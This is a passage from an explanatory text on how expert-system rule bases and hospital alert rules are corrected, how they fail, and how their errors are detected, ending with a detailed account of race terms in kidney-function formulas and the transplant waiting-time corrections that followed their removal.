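Suppose MYCIN names a bacterium and the physician disagrees. The physician asks how MYCIN reached the conclusion, and TEIRESIAS displays the rule responsible. If the rule looks sound but one of its conditions seems false for this patient, the physician asks about that condition and sees the rule that produced it. The physician keeps working backward until they find a faulty or missing rule, then types the correction in English. TEIRESIAS translates it into MYCIN's format and prints its translation so the physician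 can check for misunderstandings before approving it.

TEIRESIAS next compared the new rule with a rule model, a summary of what the existing rules on the same subject had in common. In one of Davis's examples, most rules that identified an organism from the site of the culture and the type of infection also mentioned where the organism had entered the body. The new rule did not, so TEIRESIAS pointed out the omission and offered to add the condition. Finally, it reran the patient's case to check whether the edit produced the conclusion the physician wanted.

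This comparison can catch a slip, such as a forgotten condition. But TEIRESIAS derives the rule model from the rules already in MYCIN. If the specialists who wrote those rules all overlooked the same thing, the comparison won't flag a new rule that also overlooks it, and may flag one that takes it into account. The final run shows only that the edit changed the result for the case the physician was looking at, not how it affects other patients. Davis demonstrated TEIRESIAS in sample sessions, which don't measure how often its warnings were right.

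### Looking for conflicts and gaps

Some errors can be found by examining the rules alone, without running patient cases. In 1982, Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe described a program that looked for such errors in ONCOCIN, an expert system that advised Stanford physicians on chemotherapy. The program grouped all the rules that set the same quantity, such as the dose of one drug, in the same circumstances. It then made a table of every combination of the conditions in those rules and entered what each rule would conclude.

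An invented example shows how this works. Suppose the dose depends on white blood cells, which may be normal, low or very low, and on platelets, which may be normal or low. That makes six combinations. There are three rules:

- If both counts are normal, give the full dose.
- If white cells are low, give 75% of the dose.
- If platelets are low, withhold the drug.

A patient with low white cells and low platelets satisfies the second and third rules, which contradict each other. A patient with very low white cells and normal platelets satisfies none, so the program has no advice for someone who may be in danger. A specialist reading the three rules one at a time could easily miss both faults. The checker would report them before anyone used the program on a patient. It also looked for rules that other rules made redundant.

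The checker will not detect a wrong dose. If the specialist wrote 75% but should have written 50%, the table is just as complete and consistent. The checker also cannot identify which of two conflicting rules is wrong. The two soybean rules about rainfall and phyllosticta leaf spot would have conflicted in such a table, and Edwards could not settle which was wrong even with data. A reported gap may be harmless, because some combinations never occur in patients. The tables also grow quickly, and six conditions with three possible values each give 729 combinations for someone to look through.

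### Running all the stored cases again

The program needs cases with known answers to test whether 75% is better than 50%. Politakis and Weiss (1984), in *Using Empirical Analysis to Refine Expert System Knowledge Bases*, described SEEK, a program that used such cases to suggest edits and to test them. They tried it on a rule base for diseases of the joints and connective tissue. A rule there might require, say, three major findings and one minor finding for a diagnosis to count as probable.

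SEEK worked through a cycle with the specialist:

1. It ran the rule base on all 121 stored cases and counted the correct diagnoses for each disease.
2. For each rule, it counted the missed cases that the rule would have put right if its conditions had been easier to meet. It also counted the cases in which the rule had wrongly beaten the correct diagnosis.
3. If the first number was larger, SEEK suggested loosening the rule, for example by requiring two major findings where it had required three. If the second was larger, it suggested tightening the rule.
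4. The specialist chose a suggestion that made medical sense.
5. SEEK ran all the cases again and reported how many diagnoses the edit had gained and lost for each disease. The specialist then kept the edit or dropped it.

The original rule base diagnosed 88 of the 121 cases correctly, or 73%. It was especially weak on mixed connective tissue disease, getting only 9 of 33 cases right. A later version, SEEK2, could choose the changes itself, and its developers reported that it raised the number of correct diagnoses to 119, or 98%. The same cases were used to choose the changes and to score them, so 98% is a development-set figure.

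Loosening a rule for one disease may make the system misdiagnose patients who have another. SEEK runs every case again, so its counts show this loss at once, while the other checks miss it. This protects against an editor's narrow view, but how well depends on the stored cases. If an edit spoils the diagnosis of 3% of patients, there is a 97% chance that a random collection of 121 cases contains at least one of them. If it spoils 1%, the chance is about 70%. The chance is much lower for rare diseases, and only five of SEEK's cases were polymyositis, an inflammation of the muscles.

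The specialist's veto in the fourth step can stop SEEK from adopting a change that fits the stored cases by accident, but it can also block a correct change that contradicts what the specialist believes.

### Ripple-down rules

At the Garvan Institute's pathology laboratory in Sydney, Paul Compton and colleagues ran an expert system that added comments to thyroid test results. When it entered service in the 1980s, specialists accepted 96% of its comments. Four years of corrections raised that to 99.7% and roughly doubled the size of the rule base. The work was laborious because a change that repaired one comment often spoiled another, so each repair required more testing and adjustment.

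Compton and Jansen (1990), in *A Philosophical Basis for Knowledge Acquisition*, traced this difficulty to the way experts explain themselves. Experts who give a reason are usually justifying their conclusion against an alternative they have in mind, not reporting how they reached it. The reason may be a bad one where that alternative does not arise. Ripple-down rules store each correction together with the situation that prompted it. The specialist only adds exceptions to old rules and never rewrites them.

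Here is a small example. The thyroid gland produces the hormone thyroxine, and the body raises another hormone, TSH, when it needs more. A laboratory starts with one rule:

- Rule 1: if TSH is high, comment "underactive thyroid".

The laboratory wrote the rule for patient A, who has high TSH and low thyroxine and takes no medicine. The program stores A's case with the rule. Then patient B arrives, with high TSH, normal thyroxine and a prescription for thyroxine tablets. Rule 1 gives the comment "underactive thyroid", but the pathologist wants "thyroxine dose may be too low". The program compares B with A and lists two differences: B's thyroxine is normal, and B takes tablets. The pathologist must choose at least one of them as the reason for the new comment, and picks the tablets:

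- Rule 2, an exception to Rule 1: if the patient takes thyroxine tablets, comment "thyroxine dose may be too low".

The program considers Rule 2 only when Rule 1 applies, so it skips Rule 2 for a patient who takes tablets and has normal TSH. The edit also cannot change the comment for A, whose case justified the original rule, because A takes no tablets. The pathologist repaired one case without needing to know anything about the rest of the rule base.

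If the pathologist had picked the other difference, normal thyroxine, the new comment would be right for B, and A's report would not change because A's thyroxine is low. The program would therefore accept the edit. But the next patient, C, takes no medicine and has slightly raised TSH with normal thyroxine, a common result in mild thyroid disease. C's report would warn about the dose of tablets that C does not take. The program could not catch this mistake in advance because no stored case resembled C. Once the pathologist notices it, they can easily fix it by adding an exception to Rule 2 for patients who take no tablets. The program then stores C's case and checks later edits against it.

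In this simple version, the specialist compares the new case with one earlier case. A later version, for reports that need several comments, finds all the stored cases that a new rule would affect and shows them to the specialist. For each case, the specialist either adds a condition to the rule so that the old comment stays, or agrees that the new comment belongs there too. The specialist therefore sees which patients' reports would change, whereas SEEK would give a count of diagnoses gained and lost.

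Each exception applies only under its own rule, which limits the reach of right and wrong edits equally. If thyroxine tablets matter in five parts of the rule base, the pathologist may have to enter the same knowledge five times.

Laboratories have used the method for decades. The PEIRS system went into service at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney in the early 1990s with about 200 rules. Over the next four years, a pathologist expanded it to about 2,000 rules without a programmer's help. *Experience with Ripple-Down Rules* (Compton, Peters and colleagues, 2006) describes a laboratory whose staff added more than 16,000 rules to a commercial version in 29 months, during which the system interpreted six million cases.

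All of these figures come from people with a stake in the method. Compton helped to invent it, the pathologist who maintained PEIRS was among those who published its results, and some of Compton's co-authors in 2006 worked for Pacific Knowledge Systems, which sells the software. That is no reason to doubt that the laboratories kept adding rules, which suggests that they found the systems useful. Six million cases and 16,000 rules work out to one new rule for every 375 cases, but this is not an error rate, because staff also add rules to cover new tests, and a wrong comment that nobody notices leads to no new rule. The 99.7% acceptance rate at the Garvan Institute is limited too, because it measures how often specialists agreed with a program that their own corrections had shaped.

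A check that runs only when somebody edits a rule also misses failures caused by changes elsewhere. If the laboratory starts reporting a test in different units, an unedited rule can fail, as has happened with modern hospital alerts.

### When the stored cases contain the same mistake

In most of these systems, specialists supplied the answers for the stored cases. Plant pathologists had diagnosed the soybeans. In a laboratory that uses ripple-down rules, the pathologist who writes a rule usually also decides which comment is right for the case stored with it.

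High doses of biotin, a vitamin many people take for their hair and nails, distort some thyroid tests, so that a healthy person appears to have an overactive thyroid. Suppose a pathologist doesn't know this. The expert system has a rule that low TSH and high thyroxine mean an overactive thyroid, and its stored cases include several healthy people on biotin whom the pathologist has labeled as having the condition.

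None of the four methods would expose the error. A tool like TEIRESIAS helps only once the physician objects to a conclusion, and this pathologist does not object. ONCOCIN's checker would find no conflict or gap. SEEK would count every mislabeled case as a success. With ripple-down rules, the pathologist would approve the comments as they came in and see no need for an exception. Neither more stored cases nor a stricter statistical test would help if the same pathologist supplied the answers.

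Then a colleague who knows about biotin adds the correct exception. SEEK would report that the edit had lost several diagnoses, and a specialist who went by the count would reject it. Ripple-down software would list the same patients as cases whose comments were about to change, so the two pathologists could at least debate the change. To settle the disagreement, they would need evidence that didn't depend on either's judgment, which they could get by asking the patients to stop taking biotin for a few days and then repeating the blood test.

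## Hospital alert rules that stopped working after a change

Many hospitals run a rule base inside their electronic health record, the software that stores patients' diagnoses, prescriptions and test results. An alert rule combines coded data about a patient, a condition, and a message that appears when the condition is true. One rule at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston concerned amiodarone, a heart drug that often disturbs the thyroid:

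- If the patient has taken amiodarone (drug code 40) for at least a year and has had no TSH test in the past year, suggest a TSH test.

A doctor can read this rule and judge whether it makes sense, and hospital staff called knowledge engineers can edit it. These engineers managed more than 7,000 rules at Partners HealthCare, the Brigham's parent organization, according to *A study of diverse clinical decision support rule authoring environments*.

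In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four failures of alert rules at the Brigham, only one of which came from an edit to a rule.

### The lead-screening rule

Massachusetts law requires regular lead tests for children. The Brigham's alert for two-year-olds was meant to appear for any child between 23 and 29 months old with no lead result from the previous six months. Similar alerts covered children aged one, three and four.

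After finding the amiodarone failure by chance in 2013, Wright and colleagues plotted how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts had fired over the years. Firings of the alert for two-year-olds dropped abruptly in 2009, went to zero, and returned just as abruptly in 2011. The alerts for the other ages kept firing as usual.

Finding out why took some investigation. Knowledge engineers were supposed to record every edit in a separate database, but its last entry for this rule was from 2006. An automatic log showed several edits around the times when the alerts stopped and restarted, but a bug in the log kept the team from working out their order or dates. The team eventually had old backup tapes restored and compared the versions of the rule.

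Someone had added two clauses to the rule, one about the child's gender and one about smoking status. Each needed a value, such as "female" or "never smoked", but both were blank. The rule fired only if all its clauses were true, and the software treated a blank clause as false, so the rule could not fire for any child.

The failure lasted 850 days. To estimate how many alerts were missing, the researchers fitted a trend to the days when the alert worked, allowing for weekends, and compared the expected number with the actual number. About 176,700 alerts were missing, or 208 a day. The number of children affected is much smaller, because the same alert can appear several times in one visit. Some doctors presumably ordered the test without a reminder, and nobody counted the children who went untested.

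The team never learned why anyone added the clauses. Their best guess is that a knowledge engineer meant to edit another rule and opened this one by mistake. If so, it was a slip that ordinary testing would miss, because a tester would have checked the rule that was supposed to change. Rerunning stored cases would have exposed the fault if the cases included a two-year-old who was due for a test. A search for blank clauses would have found it without any patient data.

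Somebody eventually deleted the two clauses, again without recording it, and the alerts resumed. The researchers discovered the failure about two years after it ended.

### Failures that did not start with an edit

The other three failures began outside the rules.

| Alert affected | What changed | Duration | How people noticed | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead test at age two | Someone added two blank clauses | 850 days | Plot of past alerts | 176,708 alerts lost |
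| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | The drug's code | Over three years | Failed demonstration | 9,774 alerts lost |
| All alerts | A software upgrade | A few days | Complaints from users | 859,182 extra alerts |
| Aspirin or a similar drug for heart disease | An outside service that classifies drugs | 19 days | Complaints from users | 69,592 extra alerts |

The amiodarone failure was the hardest to see. In November 2009 the drug's code in the record system changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the rule. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so their alerts continued. New patients had the new code, but the rule applied only to patients who had taken the drug for a year. The number of alerts therefore held steady for a year, then fell slowly as patients with the old code stopped taking amiodarone. In February 2013 one of the researchers was demonstrating the system when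 the alert did not appear for several test patients. Staff corrected the rule the next day, and the number of alerts jumped back up.

The upgrade included a small cleanup of the alert-processing code that programmers expected to have no effect. Afterward, the system recommended mammograms and Pap smears for a healthy two-month-old boy. In the fourth failure, the drug classification service restarted and began reporting that no drug belonged to the class that includes aspirin. Alerts then suggested starting aspirin for patients who already took it. Users complained about both of these failures almost immediately, while the two failures that removed alerts went on for years.

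### How often the rule's author was at fault

Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, who are responsible for clinical software at their hospitals. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction and 19 had at least one a year. Eighteen named software upgrades as a contributing factor, 18 named changes to codes or data fields, and 12 named rules that someone had accidentally switched on or off. The results don't list mistaken edits to a rule's conditions as a factor, so the survey is little help in judging how common those are. The survey went to a professional mailing list, and officers who had seen a malfunction may have been more likely to reply.

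A later collection separates the causes better. In 2018, Wright, Ai and colleagues, in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, classified 68 cases from 14 US health care organizations. Their ten causes fall into three groups:

- In 31 cases, someone made an error in designing, building, changing or switching a rule. These include 14 build errors, in which the design was sound but someone entered it wrongly, and 11 errors of conception, in which the design itself was wrong.
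- In 30 cases, something around the rule changed or failed, such as a drug code, a unit of measurement, the record software or an outside service.
- In 7 cases, the fault arose when staff moved rules from one computer environment to another, for example from the test system to the live one.

Human error in the rules and changes around them were thus about equally common in this collection. But 37 of the 68 alerts had been wrong since they went live, so many of the human errors must have been in new rules. Adding a faulty rule is an edit to the rule base, but it is a different risk from breaking a rule that worked. An editor can break a working rule without opening it. In one case, a knowledge engineer corrected a list of codes for coronary artery disease to repair one alert, not knowing that another alert used the same list, and the second alert malfunctioned.

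Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, looked for failures at Oregon Health and Science University instead of waiting for reports. They examined the history of 226 alert rules over five years and confirmed four malfunctions, none of which users or analysts had noticed. A pharmacy update had put a different record for a blood thinner on the list that doctors order from. One rule referred to a department that the hospital had closed. An influenza alert had stayed off for two seasons because the analyst who normally switched it on was on leave.

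The fourth came from a direct edit. An alert reminded doctors to prescribe a drug such as aspirin for coronary artery disease, and it stayed silent if the patient already took one. In October 2010 someone added anticoagulants, another type of blood thinner, to the drugs that would silence it. A reviewer reading the new rule would have expected fewer alerts, but the number at least doubled on the same day. It never became clear why the rule was edited or why the alerts increased.

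### Errors of conception

Comparing a rule with what its author intended can reveal a slip, but an error of conception is harder to find because the rule matches the author's intention. Several of the nine medication-route malfunctions that Wright and colleagues collected in 2022 seem to be errors of conception.

Several hospitals had an alert that suggested a beta-blocker for certain heart patients who were not taking one. The alert rules listed every beta-blocker by ingredient, including timolol, which comes as eye drops for glaucoma. As a result, the alert did not fire for heart patients whose only beta-blocker was in their eye drops. Separate hospitals failed to exclude the eye drops, so a second reviewer with the same training could easily make the same mistake.

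Another hospital had a setting that turned off warnings about duplicate drugs if the patient received the drugs by different routes. This is sensible for an antifungal shampoo and an antifungal tablet, but dangerous for anticoagulants, because a patient who gets one as a tablet and another by injection may bleed.

Some of a rule's assumptions are correct at first and become wrong later. One alert suggested help with quitting for smokers who were not taking a drug to quit. Its list of these drugs included varenicline, which was then only a tablet for smokers. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. When the spray entered the hospital's drug database, it was automatically added to the list, so smokers who used it no longer triggered the alert. One of the researchers found the problem after seeing an advertisement for the spray on Facebook.

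More recent cases suggest that design and build errors remain common. *Applying an Empirical Taxonomy to Alert Malfunctions in a Pragmatic Trial* (2025) describes eight malfunctions of an alert for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure, most of them due to errors in how the alert was conceived or built. *Leveraging 10 Days of Alert Malfunction* (Ferro, Tobias and colleagues, 2026) describes an alert at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia that failed even though several groups had developed it in phases. It fired 1,866 times in five days, clinicians dismissed it 91% of the time, and the hospital withdrew it within ten days.

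### A set of edits that passed a second test

*A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* provides a better-documented example of edits that probably helped. It describes a program that checks prescriptions for anticoagulants in South Korean hospitals. In pilot tests in late 2023, the program produced 667 alerts, and pharmacists judged 583 (87.4%) technically correct, meaning the alert fired as intended on the patient's actual data. The team then made the 15 rule changes mentioned in the first section.

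The team tested the revised program on new prescriptions from two days in 2024, and all 88 alerts were technically correct. If the old fault rate of 12.6% had persisted and faults occurred independently, the chance of this result would be less than 1 in 100,000. At two other hospitals, 425 of 434 alerts were technically correct. The team had also retrained the program's machine-learning component after the pilot, so the rule edits may not explain all of the improvement, but about three quarters of the 88 alerts came from rules.

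Pharmacists also reviewed every anticoagulant prescription in these tests, including those without an alert, so they could have found missing alerts as well as wrong ones. They found no missing alerts among the 12 prescriptions that needed a pharmacist to intervene, but with so few prescriptions, the true detection rate could be as low as 74%. The 88 alerts also can have tested only a fraction of the rule base, which has 1,129 rules for drug interactions alone. Technical correctness does not cover medical content either, since a rule with the wrong dose limit would still fire as intended.

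### Finding silent failures by counting alerts

Few hospitals can afford to have pharmacists review every prescription, but counting alerts is much cheaper. In one of the 68 cases that Wright and colleagues classified, an outside service for checking imaging orders lost its connection for four days. Nobody complained, but automatic monitoring detected the problem because a rule that normally fired more than 1,000 times a day had stopped firing.

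Kassakian and colleagues tested the control chart, a standard method. If an alert's count varies only by chance, its standard deviation is roughly the square root of its average. An alert that averages 80 a month would then have a standard deviation of about 9, and nearly all months should fall within three standard deviations of the average, between 53 and 107. The blood thinner alert in Oregon had fired 60 to 100 times a month for years before it fell below 10, far below such limits.

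A slow decline like the one in the amiodarone alert may stay within the limits for a long time. The charts therefore also flag eight counts in a row on the same side of the average. This rule catches smaller changes but causes false alarms. Over five years of monthly counts, a stable alert has about a one in five chance of producing such a run by luck.

The method worked on the 154 of 226 rules that had a long enough stable period. It flagged 18 of the 19 histories that an expert had judged suspicious by eye, and 44 others that had looked normal to the expert. Of the 21 histories the expert found suspicious among all 226 rules, four were malfunctions, eight had innocent explanations and nine remained unexplained. The record system overwrote the old version of a rule with each edit, which made changes from years earlier hard to trace. The researchers thought that checking counts as they came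 in would make the causes much easier to find.

Counting misses rules that were wrong from the start, because their counts never change. It can also miss an edit that drops some of the right patients and adds as many wrong ones. A good edit can change the count as much as a bad one, so someone still has to find out why it changed.

### Why these cases give no rate of harm

These studies don't show what share of edits were harmful, because they report neither the number of harmful edits nor the total. Nobody counted the edits that worked, and the Brigham could not have done so from its records, because staff had left some edits out of the database and the automatic log was faulty.

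The count of harmful edits is also incomplete. Users had reported 37 of the 68 classified cases, and users mostly notice alerts that should not be there, so the 18 cases of missing alerts probably understate how common those are. The collection left out most faults that testing had caught before a rule went live, so it can't be used to estimate how often testing works. David Bates, one of the Brigham researchers, acknowledged in Health Data Management's *Malfunctions are common with clinical decision support systems* that they had no firm idea how widespread malfunctions were.

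The Oregon study comes closest to giving a rate. It found four malfunctions in 8,300 months of alert activity, which is a little more than one a year for a hospital with 200 alerts. If all nine unexplained histories were also malfunctions, the figure would be nearly four a year. But this is a rate per alert, and only one of the four confirmed malfunctions came from editing a rule's logic. To get a rate per edit, a hospital would have to log every edit automatically and check a random sample, including edits nobody had complained about.

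## Race terms in clinical formulas

For about two decades, American laboratories used formulas that raised the estimated kidney function of every Black patient by a fixed percentage. Faulty alert rules can last for years because nobody looks at them, but these race terms lasted even though anyone could read them. The percentage was printed in the formulas, and some laboratory reports showed two results, one for African American patients and one for everyone else.

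### One patient, three results

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the amount of fluid the kidneys filter each minute, in milliliters, adjusted to a standard body size. To measure it directly, clinicians give the patient a marker substance and track how fast the kidneys clear it. Laboratories usually calculate an estimated GFR (eGFR) from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter less.

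For a man with creatinine above 0.9 mg/dL, the equation that most guidelines recommended from 2009 was

eGFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if he is Black

For a 55-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.6, the creatinine term is 4^−1.209, or 0.187, and the age term is 0.680. His eGFR is 17.9 without the race multiplier and 20.8 with it.

In the United States, a patient who is not yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant once eGFR falls to 20. This man qualifies if his record lists him as White but not if it lists him as Black. At his age, a White man reaches the threshold at a creatinine of about 3.3 and a Black man at about 3.7. If his eGFR falls by 2 a year, the multiplier delays his eligibility by about 16 months.

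The equation that replaced this one in 2021 has no race term and slightly different numbers elsewhere. It gives him 19.1, whatever his race.

### What the data supplied and what experts decided

The first widely used equation with a race term came from the Modification of Diet in Renal Disease study in 1999. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, quote the reason its developers gave: "on average, black persons have greater muscle mass than white persons." More muscle produces more creatinine, so by this reasoning a Black patient with high creatinine might have healthier kidneys than that level would normally indicate.

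The figure 1.159 in the 2009 equation came from a regression on data from people whose GFR had been measured directly. At the same age, sex and creatinine, the measured GFR of Black participants was about 16% higher on average. But experts decided to include race as a variable, to allow it only two values, Black and not Black, and to attribute the difference to muscle.

Part of the fitted 16% could reflect a comparison between different kinds of patients. Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, describe the 8,254 people whose data were used to fit the 2009 equation. Among the non-Black participants, 37% had diabetes and 17% were prospective kidney donors, compared with 11% and 3% of the Black participants.

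Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD*, had better data for checking this, from 1,248 people with chronic kidney disease in a single American study. The 458 Black participants had the same average age as the others and nearly the same average measured GFR, but higher creatinine. The fitted race difference in these patients was 12.8%, smaller than the 15.9% in the 2009 equation and the 21.2% in the earlier one.

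The race multiplier may not hold outside the United States. Inker and colleagues cite work that supported a lower multiplier for African Europeans than for African Americans, which would be odd if the multiplier reflected a fixed biological trait of Black people.

### Testing the muscle explanation

If muscle explains the difference, adding a measure of muscle to the regression should shrink the race coefficient toward zero. Hsu and colleagues tried this with several measures.

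| Added to creatinine, age and sex | Remaining race difference in GFR |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.8% |
| Height | 12.0% |
| Fat-free mass | 12.4% |
| Creatinine excreted in urine over 24 hours | 10.7% |
| Phase angle (an electrical measure of body tissue) | 10.5% |
| All four together | 8.7% |

The Black participants had more fat-free mass on average, 62.3 kg compared with 58.6 kg. They were also heavier overall, and these were research volunteers with kidney disease, so the figures are not evidence about Black Americans in general. Fat-free mass accounted for almost none of the race difference, and all four measures together accounted for about a third.

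Fat-free mass includes organs and water, and the researchers estimated it from electrical resistance, so a better measure of muscle might explain more of the difference. But daily creatinine excretion more closely reflects how much creatinine the body makes, which is what the muscle theory is about, and accounting for it also left most of the difference unexplained. Hsu and colleagues also did not find that Black participants ate more protein or that their kidneys secreted creatinine differently. They suggest that the gut may remove different amounts of creatinine, which nobody had measured, and that social or economic factors related to race may contribute.

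Obayemi and colleagues call the muscle claim a misconception with no evidence behind it. That is slightly too strong for the averages in this sample, but the claim mostly fails to explain the multiplier.

### How a belief outlived its revisions

Researchers cut the first kidney equation from six variables to four in 2000, adjusted its weights in 2006, and published new equations in 2009 and 2012. Every version that used creatinine kept the race term. New data could correct the size of the multiplier, but refitting the equation could not test whether muscle explained the difference in creatinine between the groups. As long as that difference remained, each new fit seemed to confirm that race belonged in the formula.

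The 2009 equation, which included the race multiplier, also passed the usual test for a prediction formula. According to *Estimated glomerular filtration rate in observational and interventional studies in chronic kidney disease*, it was validated separately on 3,896 people from 16 studies and was less biased than its predecessor. Someone who judged the race term by overall accuracy therefore had no reason to remove it.

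Laboratories began to calculate eGFR automatically, and guidelines recommended the version that included race. A doctor who doubted the muscle theory still received a number that depended on the patient's recorded race. That number informed decisions about specialist referral, drug doses and transplants. Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, use eGFR to show that even a simple formula depends on many judgments. Someone has to choose the data and the inputs, decide that agreement with measured GFR is the goal, and decide which results trigger treatment.

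It is hard to say who was responsible for the term because so many organizations were involved. A proposed class action accuses the United Network for Organ Sharing, which manages the transplant waiting list, of encouraging hospitals to use the race adjustment. Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed* reports that the network asked to leave the case in September 2026, arguing that its policy was "silent" about how hospitals calculated the scores.

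### Removing the term

Major hospitals began to challenge the race term in 2020, and some stopped applying the multiplier, which gave Black patients the result the equation would have given a non-Black patient. According to Inker and colleagues, nobody had evaluated the accuracy of the results without the multiplier against measured GFR at the time.

They then did so and, as a second edit, refitted the whole equation to the original data without a race variable. This refit is the 2021 equation. They tested all the versions on 4,050 people from 12 other studies, 579 of whom were Black.

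| Creatinine equation | Median error, Black participants | Median error, non-Black participants | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| 2009, multiplier dropped | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| 2021 refit without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |

Dropping the multiplier without refitting was the worst of the three options for Black patients. Refitting halved their error by raising everyone's estimate by about 3.5, which introduced an error of similar size for non-Black patients. The difference between the groups stayed at 7.6.

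Refitting the equation on the same inputs could not have much reduced the difference in error between Black and non-Black patients. An equation without race must give the same estimate for a Black and a non-Black patient of the same age, sex and creatinine, although their measured GFRs differ on average. Refitting can only shift the resulting error between the two groups. Inker and colleagues confirmed this by varying the weight of Black participants in the fitting data from 0% to 100%. The errors moved from one group to the other, but the difference between the groups did not change.

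The size of each group's error is less certain than the difference between the two errors. When Inker and colleagues adjusted for differences in how the studies had measured GFR, the 2009 equation no longer overestimated the GFR of Black participants and instead underestimated that of the others, but the difference remained the same. By a rough calculation from the medians in the table, a multiplier of about 1.11 would have made the two errors equal. The old multiplier was therefore too large for these participants, but using no multiplier was further from that value.

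The change disadvantages some non-Black patients. A 55-year-old White man with a creatinine of 3.4 has an eGFR of 19.2 under the 2009 equation, which is low enough to start building up waiting time, but 20.5 under the 2021 equation, which is too high.

### Which error is worse

Supporters of removal argue that doctors applied a population average, backed by a belief about bodies that nobody had properly tested, to anyone whose record said "Black." This argument doesn't require creatinine to be the same in Black and non-Black patients. The category covered people of very different ancestry. In Hsu and colleagues' sample, the middle half of Black participants had about 75% to 88% African ancestry, and people with one Black parent may fall well below that. The errors also fell on a group with disproportionately high rates of kidney failure. A late referral can mean that a patient misses the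 chance of a transplant before dialysis, while an early referral mostly means an extra appointment.

Hsu and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that their data did not support removing race from equations based on creatinine. Without race, 31% of estimates for Black participants fell within 10% of the measured value, compared with 42% when the equation included it. An eGFR that is too low can lead a doctor to stop metformin, a diabetes drug, too early or to withhold a scan that needs contrast dye. Inker and colleagues add that an eGFR that is too high can hide kidney disease in non-Black patients and expose them to treatments that are unsafe for weak kidneys. According to MDedge, Andrew Levey, a developer of the equations, and his coauthors called for "a more cautious approach" in 2020. They proposed telling patients how the formula used race, letting them decline to be classified by race,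 and using another blood test more often.

For the man with a creatinine of 3.6, the disputed difference is smaller than the formula's ordinary error. If Hsu and colleagues' 12.8% replaced the 15.9%, his eGFR would be 20.2, just above the transplant threshold. But all these equations come within 30% of the measured value in only 85% to 90% of people, and a patient whose true GFR is 20 can easily get an estimate of 15 or 25. Because individual estimates are so uncertain, it makes sense to ask which error would hurt him more, and at the transplant threshold that favors leaving race out. The case for leaving it out is weaker for drug doses, where errors in either direction can cause harm.

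The other blood test, which measures a protein called cystatin C that the kidneys also filter, largely avoids the dispute. Hsu and colleagues found that at the same measured GFR, cystatin C levels differed by only 0.03% between Black and non-Black participants. An equation using cystatin C, age and sex had median errors of about 0.3 in both groups and was about as accurate for Black participants as the creatinine equation with race. In *Cystatin C–Based Equation to Estimate GFR without the Inclusion of Race and Sex*, Pottel, Björk and colleagues later reported that their equation was more accurate than common equations in cohorts from Europe, the United States and Africa. Experts had spent two decades adjusting a weight to compensate for the flaws of creatinine, when cystatin C needed no such adjustment. However, cystatin C costs more, and laboratories have had trouble standardizing it.

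### Giving waiting time back

A hospital can replace a formula quickly, but the old results remain in patients' histories. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets American transplant policy, banned eGFR calculations with a race term on July 27, 2022, but the ban did not restore the waiting time that Black patients had already lost. Poff (2025), in *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*, reports that from January 5, 2023, every kidney transplant program had a year to search its list for Black candidates whom the old formula had delayed and to request a correction.

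More than 21,000 Black candidates received a waiting-time adjustment, with a median gain of 1.7 years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The average wait for a kidney is three to five years. Researchers from three Boston hospitals compared transplant rates before and after the policy and found that it was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates, according to Boston Medical Center's *New study finds early success in a nationwide intervention*. ConsultantLive reports that the study found no significant change in transplants from deceased donors for non-Black candidates. Some candidates must still have moved down the list, because the policy reordered it without adding kidneys, but a small loss spread over many people is hard to detect.

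Programs calculated the 1.7-year delay with a race-free formula, which tends to underestimate the GFR of Black patients. The figure therefore doesn't measure how late the old formula was relative to true kidney function. If programs had been able to measure GFR directly, they would probably have credited less time. The transplant gains don't show which formula is more accurate either, since giving any group more waiting time would raise its transplant rate.

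Many eligible patients may have received no correction. At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, Obayemi and colleagues found that 109 of 274 Black candidates gained time, 2.7 years on average, while 104 had no usable laboratory results in the hospital's records. Other clinics or commercial laboratories often held patients' old tests. Nine candidates had died before staff evaluated them. Nationally, 32% of Black candidates' listings received a correction in the first year, according to CU Anschutz.

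Since September 10, 2025, the rules have required each program to have a written procedure for confirming a candidate's race, searching for old results and telling candidates the outcome. Hospitals therefore have to record race more carefully in order to undo the effects of the race term.

### Tests the removal passed

Removing race was also an edit by experts, and the 2021 refit went through more checks than most edits in the earlier sections. Inker and colleagues tested it on people outside the fitting data and reported errors separately for each group. In both groups, at least 85% of its estimates were within 30% of measured GFR, which guidelines consider acceptable. A task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology then spent ten months comparing the options. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* lists the task force's six criteria,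 including accuracy, the availability of tests, consequences for care and the interests of patients.

The refit would have failed a test requiring errors to be no more unequal than before. The task force knowingly accepted this because it was weighing accuracy against other aims. The added error was therefore a deliberate trade-off, like the sepsis physician's decision to accept more false alarms, rather than an imported mistake. But the check was less independent than it could have been, because the task force relied mainly on a study by Inker and colleagues that four of its members, including Inker, had co-written.

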